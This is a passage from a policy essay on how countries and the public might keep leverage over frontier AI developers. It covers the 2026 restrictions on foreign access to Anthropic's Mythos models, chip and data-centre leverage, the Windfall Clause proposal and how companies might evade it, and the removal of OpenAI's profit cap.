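Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users. The US government approved it for a group of US organisations on 26 June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and some other early testers had kept the older preview version throughout, while the order had cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The EU negotiated for access, and on 10 September its spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic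 grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). By then Anthropic had announced the next version, Mythos 5.1, which also went to US organisations first, according to the technology site tbreak.

The current version of Mythos is open to vetted organisations, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists no nationality requirement. Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same underlying model with safeguards. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks. Most foreign users therefore lack only some abilities in cybersecurity and biology, which most Americans lack too.

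These restrictions were short and fairly narrow, and they did not permanently exclude anyone. Still, foreign governments seem to have had little influence over them. An American company and the American government settled the June dispute between themselves. The rest of the world benefited because Anthropic happened to be unable to cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans. That may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality.

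### Whether a lead fades or grows

A country that loses access to American models may soon be able to get similar ones. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Some of these may be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no foreign government can switch them off. The best open models are still some months behind closed ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put the general lag at more than six months, but reported that some open models nearly matched closed ones in certain abilities after three.

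A lag of that length matters more when AI progresses faster. A country that is always six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but 25% if it doubles every three months. Developers may also stop publishing their best models. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are already moving away from open release, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose open release as the models become more dangerous.

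In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a leading and a following bloc to examine when a lead of this kind fades and when it becomes entrenched. Better AI lets the leader deploy it more widely, wider deployment teaches the leader how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower narrows the gap through imitation and catch-up investment. If these effects outweigh the leader's feedback loop, the gap closes, as it has with most earlier general-purpose technologies. Otherwise, even a head start of a few months keeps growing.

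Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The two blocs converged in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 51% the leader became at least 100 times richer.

Sytsma drew each assumption evenly from a wide range because nobody knows the true values, so those percentages are not odds. The rate at which a technological lead grows by itself ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, where a positive value means that the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the runs would have assumed self-improvement from the start. The first row of the table is calculated from that range, and the others come from Sytsma's results.

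| | Self-improving AI | No self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Runs in which the leader became 100 times richer | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share of those outcomes that a late, medium-strength response prevented | 6% | 68% |

An extreme gap followed in about 78% of the model's runs with self-improvement and about 5% of those without it. This suggests that a decisive lead depends mostly on whether AI will accelerate its own development faster than others can copy the results. The model does not show that such a lead is likely.

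In the last row, a follower waits until the leader is five times richer, then restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. This usually works without self-improvement, but with it, even the strongest version of the policy prevented only about a quarter of the extreme outcomes when the follower used it early, and fewer when it waited. Sytsma's follower is a rival bloc and the model leaves out alliances, so the results are little direct evidence about Japan or the Netherlands. But the policy that worked best depends on chips, and several of the countries best placed to withhold them don't have frontier AI.

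### What these countries still have to offer

The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and Taiwan makes the chips themselves. Leicht thinks that as long as frontier AI needs these products, their makers can keep investing in them without fear of losing their place in the supply chain. Replacing these makers would be slow. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and even if an AI designed a better machine, someone would still have to make it.

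An embargo would be less powerful than this suggests, because the leading state would keep all the chips it already had. South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American military support, so they seem unlikely to cut off American companies except in desperation.

Electricity and land give more countries something to offer. American developers want more data centres than the United States can easily power or its voters will tolerate. Leicht suggests that other countries host these data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the AI they support. The United States would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. But dozens of countries can offer a site and a power station, so no single host can ask for much. This leverage should last as long as developers keep building abroad, and a data centre takes one to six years to complete.

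Minerals will probably keep their value for longer. An economy full of data centres and robots would need more copper and rare earths than today's. AI might help find new deposits or cheaper substitutes, but opening a mine takes years. Buyers can stockpile in the meantime, however, and a country that exports raw ore has little leverage if another country refines it.

Manufacturing skill might become more valuable for a while. Drugs and robots invented by AI still have to be made in factories, so Leicht advises Germany, Italy and Japan to build on their manufacturing and India to build on its biotech production. These countries would need frontier AI themselves to stay ahead. The advantage ends when robots can build and run factories without experienced people.

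A country's customers give it less leverage over AI developers than they appear to. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a developer normally gains from every new country it sells to. But when computing power is scarce, the developer may find enough domestic customers to buy everything it can supply. If the AI-driven economy grows faster than the rest of the world economy, foreign customers will matter less every year.

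A government's legal power over a foreign AI company depends partly on how many customers the company has in that country. The government can fine the company or ban its products, but the company can leave if the penalties exceed what it earns there. Jurisdiction over a data centre gives a government more leverage, because the owner cannot move it. Governments also decide whether foreign inspectors may enter their territory, which matters to a leading AI state that wants a safety treaty.

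Talent is likely to lose its value early. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. They hope that an inspiring project could "call home" many of those who emigrated. That would help only while AI research depends on people. If AI takes over most of the research, the country with the most computing power will be able to run the most AI researchers.

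A poor country can affect the legitimacy of a new international arrangement by recognising or denouncing it, and its vote in the United Nations General Assembly counts as much as any other. AI does not directly erode this leverage, but the leverage exists only if leaders want the country's approval. A change of government in the leading state could suddenly end it, whatever happens in AI.

### Self-sufficiency and the pooling of resources

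The June order also strengthened an old argument that Europe should build its own technology. The Czech journalist Jan Sedlák, in *Zákaz Mythosu je dalším „proplesknutím“ Evropy*, took the order as proof that the United States could cut Europe off at any time. Leicht accepts that the danger is real but thinks that self-sufficiency would make it worse.

A government might begin by requiring its own offices to buy domestic AI. If the domestic product is worse, the government will need further rules to keep foreign products out, and companies that must use the domestic one will struggle to compete with foreign rivals. Those companies will ask for protection too, and the barriers will spread through the economy. The country will end up with little that anyone else wants to buy. Leicht writes that a second-best AI supply chain is "uniquely uninteresting" to a country that already has the best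 one. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. A country that shut itself off during an AI boom would probably grow more slowly than the countries ahead of it.

Abecassis and colleagues think that mid-sized economies must now choose between relying on American or Chinese AI, whose owners can restrict the service or demand worse terms, and falling behind without it. Instead of national self-sufficiency, they propose a more ambitious joint project, like the Airbus aircraft consortium or the physics laboratory CERN, that would pool computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models that all members could use. Pooling suits AI because most of the cost of a new model comes before anyone uses it, and countries that share a model pay that cost only once.

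The sums are large, but a group of rich countries could afford them. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion. Catching up in computing power would be harder. In October 2025, the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The EU plans five large facilities by 2027 with more than 100,000 chips each, which would narrow the gap if the United States added no more computing power.

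Most of those chips would also come from American companies, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to them. The project is supposed to protect its members from export controls, but the US government could use export controls against it, at least until the members can make their own chips, which would take several years even if they began now.

The two sides disagree about whether a second-best model is worth having. Leicht is right that it gives the United States little reason to make concessions, but Abecassis and colleagues are right that it would make a refusal less damaging, which also helps in a negotiation. A European agency with a model six months behind the frontier could have kept working through the summer of 2026, and the EU could have taken its time over the terms for Mythos 5. The members can avoid most of the damage that Leicht describes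 if they keep their model as insurance and let companies buy the best AI on the market. Forcing companies to use it would hurt the exports that give the members leverage.

### How quickly leverage declines

As AI models improve, countries lose some kinds of bargaining leverage faster than others, and what they physically control comes to matter more than what their people know. Researchers and customers could lose much of their bargaining value within a few years. Chip factories would keep theirs for longer, and mines and power stations probably would too. A rich country with expertise but few physical assets may therefore lose more leverage than a poorer one with minerals and spare electricity. Physical assets would offer little leverage against a leader whose AI improved itself so fast that it gained a decisive strategic advantage, because that leader could seize a mine or a port.

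This makes a modified form of the leverage objection plausible for most countries. They will keep some leverage, but what they can offer today is probably worth more than what they will be able to offer in ten years. They also need to be careful about what they accept in return. Access to frontier models is the obvious thing to ask for, but the June order showed that the United States can withdraw it in an evening. A country that trades its chip exports for access could lose that access after giving up something that would take years to replace. Chips and data centres on its own territory are safer, because it could still run an open-weight model on them if the United States cut off access to American models.

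## The Windfall Clause for AI companies

Chips and minerals give leverage only to the countries that have them. A promise from AI companies could also cover people whose governments have nothing to bargain with. Under a Windfall Clause, a company signs a contract now to give away part of any future windfall, meaning profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them.

The idea goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which proposed a common good principle: people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity, guided by widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could still profit, for example by keeping everything they earned up to a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars a year and sharing the rest equally among all people. States could promise something similar in case one of them ever produced more than 90% of the world's output.

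Bostrom wanted companies and researchers to adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and hoped that laws and treaties would follow. A company can sign such a pledge before a safety treaty is agreed and without holding up the negotiations, so this form of early commitment avoids the delay that defenders of deferral fear if fairness and safety are negotiated together.

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed the idea into a draft policy with a payment schedule and a legal analysis. They present it as a starting point and are not very confident that companies should adopt it.

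### What a company would owe

The payment depends on the company's annual profits before tax, measured as a share of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. The thresholds therefore rise as the world economy grows. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. The last column of the table shows the payment for a company whose profits equal 5% of world product.

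| Profits as a share of world product | Rate | Payment at 5% (share of world product) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Above 10% | 50% | – |
| Total | | 0.809% |

The company would give away about 16% of its profits. With world product at roughly its present size of $120 trillion, the company would earn $6 trillion and pay $971 billion. That is an enormous donation, but it comes to only about $120 a year for each person on Earth, and the company would keep more than $5 trillion before tax.

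No company's annual profits have ever come near the 20% bracket, which would begin at $1.2 trillion. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world product and would have owed nothing. Only the oil producer Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1%. In late 2024 the most profitable company was still several hundred billion dollars short of 1%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*. A company that earned $250 billion today would owe $1.3 billion, or about half a percent of its profits. A developer that spent all its income on computing power would owe nothing, because payments are based on profits, not revenue.

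The schedule also depends on one company earning most of the profits. If five companies each earned 1% of world product, they would together pay 0.045% of it, about an eighteenth of what a single company with the same total profits would pay. Competition might pass some of the gains to customers through lower prices, but people too poor to buy much would benefit less from lower prices than from a payment.

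O'Keefe and colleagues include the 1% bracket mainly for practice. Small payments would show that the company intended to keep its commitment and would test the arrangements for spending the money before large sums were involved. Total payments also rise gradually, so a company always keeps more when it earns more and has no reason to hold its profits just below a threshold.

### Cheap now, expensive later

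A company should be most willing to sign while it thinks a windfall is unlikely and distant. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting those payments by 10% a year back to 2019 and multiplying by the 1% chance, they put the cost of the pledge at about $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

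The same method shows how fast the cost would rise. The second and third rows of this table are calculated from their assumptions.

| Chance of the windfall | Years until it begins | Cost of the pledge today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $0.65 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $170 billion |
| 50% | 5 | $1,441 billion |

A company that signs the Windfall Clause early might win goodwill from customers and governments and find it easier to hire researchers, some of whom prefer to work for socially responsible companies. Above all, governments might be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a company that had already promised to share its gains. These benefits start when the company signs, while most of the cost comes much later, if ever. But they matter only while the company needs employees and fears governments. The leverage objection applies to companies too, because near a windfall the pledge costs more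 and the company may need these benefits less.

Companies sometimes offer to share a windfall after they have earned it. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. An AI company that no government could threaten would have less reason to make such an offer.

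American corporate law also favours signing early. Directors must act in the interests of their company, but courts rarely overrule a donation that directors could reasonably expect to benefit it. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also requires donations to be reasonable. Its courts take guidance from the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income. A payment of 16% of profits would exceed that. But in the only Delaware case on this point, the courts approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum, which one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

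O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day the company signs, as it would judge share options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. In hindsight, this looks like absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook issued them. Shareholders who objected to a Windfall Clause would generally have three years from the signing to sue.

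This defence weakens as the windfall approaches. If directors pledged a fifth of the profits they expected next year, they could hardly call the cost small, and shareholders might persuade a court to stop them. A company that waits until it is sure of a windfall may therefore no longer be able to make the pledge lawfully.

### Who would get the money

The company would sign a contract with a distributor, a separate body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues describe three kinds of distributor. One is a fund whose managers, experts in fields such as public health and economics, would give grants to the projects that improve welfare most cheaply. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a group of teams that would use AI to work towards the United Nations' development goals.

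Governments and others would want to control a fund with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. The fund could recruit managers from different countries, require several of them to approve each grant, and limit how much any one country received. Its charter could give an outside party the right to sue managers who misused the money. The fund could also have branches in several countries and stop paying any branch that a government took over.

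The contract is stronger if the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's part in them. American courts often enforce a promise to a charity even without a promise in return, though California and New York require that someone has acted on the promise. The obligation would also cover the company's subsidiaries.

The Windfall Clause gives no one outside the company a say over its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that they largely leave aside who should control advanced AI. Even if the clause were perfectly enforced, other states and citizens would have an income that depended on a company they could not influence.

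### How a pledge might make a race safer

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found a selfish reason for companies to sign the clause. They added it to an earlier game-theoretic model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which several firms race to build AI that transforms society. The model assigns each firm a random capability between zero and some maximum. Each firm then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety takes time, so a firm's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest firm wins.

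Winning safely is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth something in between, 0.5 in the main example.

If the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's and both know it, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2. Losing to the leader is worth half of the leader's 0.4, or 0.2, so the runner-up stays behind. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by overtaking, so the leader accepts a 60% chance of disaster to keep its lead.

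Now suppose that both firms promise part of the prize to good causes, and that they value money spent this way at 80% of money they keep. Winning then has less of an advantage over losing, so the runner-up has less reason to overtake and the leader can take more safety precautions. In this example, a pledge of about 65% of the prize is just enough to remove the danger. The following figures are calculated from the model's equations.

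| | No clause | 65% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 100% |
| Value to the leader | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Value to the runner-up | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The leader gives away most of the prize but still more than doubles its expected payoff, because it is now certain to survive and keep the rest.

If the firms sign before they know who is ahead, they can remove the danger by pledging the whole prize. No firm then gains by winning, so none cuts safety. A firm will agree to this if the good causes are worth more to it than its chances in an unrestricted race. Those chances get worse as more firms join the race, since the leader's margin over the next firm tends to shrink. The next table, also calculated from the model's equations, assumes that capability ranges from 0 to 2 and that a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5.

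| Firms in the race | Chance of disaster without a clause | Value of the race to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.19 |

In a race between two firms, each will pledge the whole prize only if it values giving the prize to good causes at least 58% as much as keeping it. With ten firms, the threshold falls to 19%. Firms in a crowded race may even sign when they would rather see a rival win than see the money go to charity. Bova and colleagues find that firms are also more willing to pledge when they care more about beating each other, or when a low maximum capability keeps them close together.

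Bova and colleagues also find that firms which know each other's capabilities are often more willing to sign than firms which do not. This holds only if the race is close, which limits how far it counts against signing early. In the first example, a leader that is 0.5 or more ahead can be completely safe and still win, so a clause would only cost it money. The equations imply that leads this large occur in 56% of two-firm races, 24% of five-firm races and 6% of ten-firm races. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms will rarely want to leave a clause once they learn their positions, but a leader this far ahead would want to. The model therefore supports the leverage objection when one company is far ahead of the others, which is the case that most worries the objection's supporters.

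The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner then pays. The second assumption matters most because the pledge benefits the leader during the race, by calming its rivals. Once the leader has won safely, paying brings it nothing more, just as the winning country in Moorhouse's model gains nothing by handing over half of its resources.

The clause may also make the race fiercer if the winner can choose the good causes. The forum writer Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the clause would move profits from a broad group of shareholders to causes that the chief executive selects. The chief executive could spend the money on political projects, though not on personal luxuries. For people who are already very rich, controlling such a fund might be worth nearly as much as owning it. In the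 model, a donation is worth the same to the winner and the losers, but a winner that picks the causes values the donation more than the losers do. Larks proposes fixing the recipients in advance and having every company choose the same ones. The distributors in the 2020 report would partly do this, if they are independent of the company.

### Ways to avoid paying

Signing the clause might leave a company short of money before it earned any windfall. Investors could prefer a rival that had not signed, because they would keep more of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues take this objection seriously, since such a preference would help the least generous companies win. They suggest letting a signatory issue new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. But if new shares escape the obligation, a start-up could sign the clause and then sell exempt shares until the original ones made up a tiny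 part of the company. Waiting until all the major companies agree to sign would solve the problem more cleanly, but any one of them could then block the clause.

A company might also hide its profits. The contract can counter the simplest methods by counting the whole corporate group's profits worldwide. Paying the money to shareholders first would usually be illegal, because a company may pay dividends only from what is left after its debts. Selling the AI at a fair price to a company that has not signed would still trigger the clause, because the proceeds would count as profit.

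The sale is harder to deal with if it happens early. John Bridge, then a law student, describes such a case in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. A large shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The company sells the division to a buyer that has not signed the clause, takes payment in the buyer's shares, and gives these to its own shareholders, who will then receive any windfall through the buyer. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the division was worth, that the company had broken its obligations, and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

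Bridge analyses English law but expects similar problems in other common-law countries. English courts usually award damages for a broken contract. If the loss depends on future events, the judge estimates their probability, but ignores anything that is only "remote speculation". A judge could treat a claim that a company will soon earn more than 1% of world product as speculation until the year the company does so. A court can instead order the company to do what it promised, but normally will not if damages seem adequate, if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would make the company break a contract with an innocent buyer.

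A company might therefore save money by breaking the contract. Suppose it expects to owe $1 trillion and thinks a court is 40% likely to make it pay in full. Breaking the contract would then cost it $400 billion on average, plus legal fees. It could spend billions of dollars looking for loopholes in a text that its opponents drafted years earlier on a small budget.

Some of Bridge's solutions have their own problems. A panel of AI experts could set the damages, but the company would want sceptics on it and would know more about its own technology than any panel member. The contract could state that a windfall is a realistic possibility, but a judge might strike this out as a disguised penalty. Bridge concludes that a well-advised company could still escape the clause, and that supporters should have much less confidence in it.

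The argument is weaker for a company that openly earns a windfall and then refuses to pay, because, as Greenman points out in an exchange with Bridge, the distributor could easily prove its loss. But that company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or use its AI to win in court. They suggest giving distributors access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, although a company willing to threaten judges would presumably refuse to give them access.

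Bridge's most promising suggestion is that companies commit to giving shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that can't be bought elsewhere. A company could go further and place the shares in a trust on the day it signs, while they are worth little. The transfer would be irrevocable, so the distributor would not have to sue for payment years later. The company could still dilute the shares or move its AI elsewhere, so the contract would need to prevent both. Directors might be less willing to sign, because the company would be giving something up immediately.

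### Why not tax the profits?

A government can tax a windfall whether or not companies have signed a pledge, and elected politicians have a better claim than a charity to decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues support taxation and do not intend the clause to replace it. Because a company could owe both the tax and the pledged money, an earlier, shorter version of the proposal (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests reducing the pledge if the combined burden becomes too high.

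They give two main reasons for having the clause in addition to a tax. Only a few companies need to agree to the clause, whereas a new tax needs a political majority, which may be harder to win once the companies are rich enough to lobby against it. The clause could also send money abroad, while a tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collected it, which would probably be rich already. This makes the clause more valuable to foreigners than to Americans, who can vote for a tax. But foreign recipients would still depend on the American government, which could forbid payments abroad as it forbade Anthropic to serve foreigners in June 2026.

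### A fund without signatories

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report and had limited its investors' returns in 2019, but that limit was a different kind of promise. In 2023 Larks knew of no company that had made a similar pledge and backed it with a legally binding trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, still described the clause as a proposal in late 2024.

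Supporters have done more work on how the money would be received and distributed. The Future of Life Institute began to design a Windfall Trust, a fund that would belong to everyone. The trust would pay an income to the poorest people first and gradually extend it to others, creating an income floor for the whole world. In the recorded talk *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova listed legal forms it might take, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, the perpetual trust of Islamic law.

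In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit, which has since joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition of organisations founded in 2016. The nonprofit now has a broader aim, which its newsletter, by Cheng, describes as guiding society through the economic transition that AI will bring. The newsletter publishes articles by economists and other experts. This work may help governments prepare for job losses, but it does not oblige any company to pay into a fund.

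## OpenAI's profit cap and its removal

The Windfall Clause has no signatories, but OpenAI once got its investors to give up extreme profits in advance. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than it could raise from donors, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary and limited what anyone could earn from it. In October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion, it removed the limit.

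### The promise of 2019

The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. On that forecast, nearly all of that value would go to the nonprofit.

Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* gives the example of an investor who put in $10 million and could therefore get back no more than $1 billion. If the $10 million bought a claim to 1% of the company, and later share issues didn't dilute it, the claim would be worth $500 million with the company valued at $50 billion, and the cap would have no effect. At $500 billion, the claim would be worth $5 billion, but the investor would keep only $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

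The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. But the board could change the arrangement. OpenAI warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", and the intended beneficiaries of the excess profits, in principle everyone, had no vote. The company could also reinvest all its income indefinitely, leaving nothing for investors or the nonprofit.

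### How the cap loosened

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor. At first these caps became lower, as OpenAI had said they would. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors.

Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, reported that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment, then 49% until it had made a further $92 billion. Microsoft's shares would then pass to OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft could receive $105 billion in total, about eight times its investment. Kahn thought that Microsoft would have settled "far too cheaply" if OpenAI reached AGI before its competitors.

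The forum post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would grow to about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten. In the long run, an investor under such a cap gives up profits only if the investment grows by more than 20% a year. If the reports were right, OpenAI had greatly weakened its promise before it proposed to abolish the cap.

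### From the 2024 plan to the settlement

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science.

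The plan did not mention the profit caps. Press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. These figures come from *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. In February 2025 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who owned a rival company, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham, but the offer was more than three times the reported value of the stake.

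In April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the plan. They wanted the nonprofit's assets independently valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and made clear that it would remove the profit caps.

Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the final deal, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, worth $135 billion, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

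The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the warrant pays out if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and that the Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that level. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get.

### What the nonprofit would have received

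Under the old terms, the nonprofit was paid last, but its share had no upper limit. The size of that share depended on how much everyone else could take before reaching their caps. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the caps totaled about $272 billion.

The table below compares the old and new terms using that estimate. It treats the company's value as a single sum to divide, and ignores taxes, later investors and the nonprofit's own small capped stake. The third column shows the split if all the caps rose by 20% a year for 15 years, to about $4.2 trillion.

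| Company's value | Old terms, fixed caps | Old terms, caps after 15 years of rises | New terms, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 0 | 0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $809 billion | $1,300 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19,728 billion | $15,809 billion | $5,200 billion |

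With fixed caps, the nonprofit does better under the old terms once the company is worth more than about $368 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low. If the caps were twice as high, the threshold would be about $735 billion. If the caps instead rose for 15 years, it would be about $5.7 trillion.

As the first row shows, the Foundation now has a valuable stake even if the company does only moderately well, whereas under the old terms it might have received nothing. The last row shows what it gave up. If the company were worth $20 trillion, the warrant would have to be worth more than half of that to make up the difference, even if the caps had risen for 15 years.

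Uncertainty about OpenAI's future also made the old claim more valuable. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of being worth $5 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its average value is then $500 billion, which makes the Foundation's 26% worth $130 billion. The old claim with fixed caps would have been worth $473 billion on average, because it would have paid $4.7 trillion if the company succeeded. The loss of $343 billion is within the range that Mowshowitz suggests, from $250 billion to more than $500 billion. But if the company reached $5 trillion only after the caps had risen for 15 years, the old claim would have been worth $81 billion on average, and the Foundation would be better off with its shares.

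So the critics' largest figures depend on whether the reported rises were real and applied to most investors. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI can fully assess the exchange, because the company has not published the details of the caps or the size of the warrant.

Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit programme at UCLA's law school, gave a lower estimate of the old claim. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, she said the nonprofit was probably entitled to at most half of future profits. Half would still be nearly twice the 26% it received. At the late-2024 valuation of $157 billion, half would have been worth $78.5 billion, not counting the value of the nonprofit's legal control of the company.

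### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI mainly argued that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. Its lawyers made this case in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, while OpenAI could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares. Many potential investors had declined for this reason, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI could have lost $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank if it had missed a year-end deadline.

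OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would benefit sooner. The board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". It would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. Under the old terms, it might have waited a long time. Kahn estimated in 2023 that OpenAI would take about a decade to pay Microsoft what it was owed, even if its profits doubled every year.

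Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but sees no reason to remove the caps on money that earlier investors had already put in. Microsoft, one of those earlier investors, could have received at most $105 billion under the 2023 terms. At the October valuation its shares were worth $135 billion, and if OpenAI reaches $5 trillion and Microsoft keeps its 27%, they will be worth $1.35 trillion.

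OpenAI might answer that it could not ignore its existing investors. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and according to Sherwood News the same deadline could have wrecked their strained partnership. This explains why Microsoft could bargain for good terms for itself, but it does not make those terms fair to the nonprofit, whose intended beneficiaries had nothing to withhold from OpenAI.

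The exchange made one part of the promise safer, because the Foundation now owns shares that OpenAI cannot take back by changing a formula, although it can dilute them by issuing more. But ordinary shares protect the public less if OpenAI becomes extremely successful. The cap would have paid most if OpenAI captured a large part of the world's income, which is when people without AI would have the least leverage to ask for a share. In that case the Foundation would now get about a quarter of the company's value, plus whatever the warrant is worth, instead of nearly all of it.

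### Who could enforce the promise

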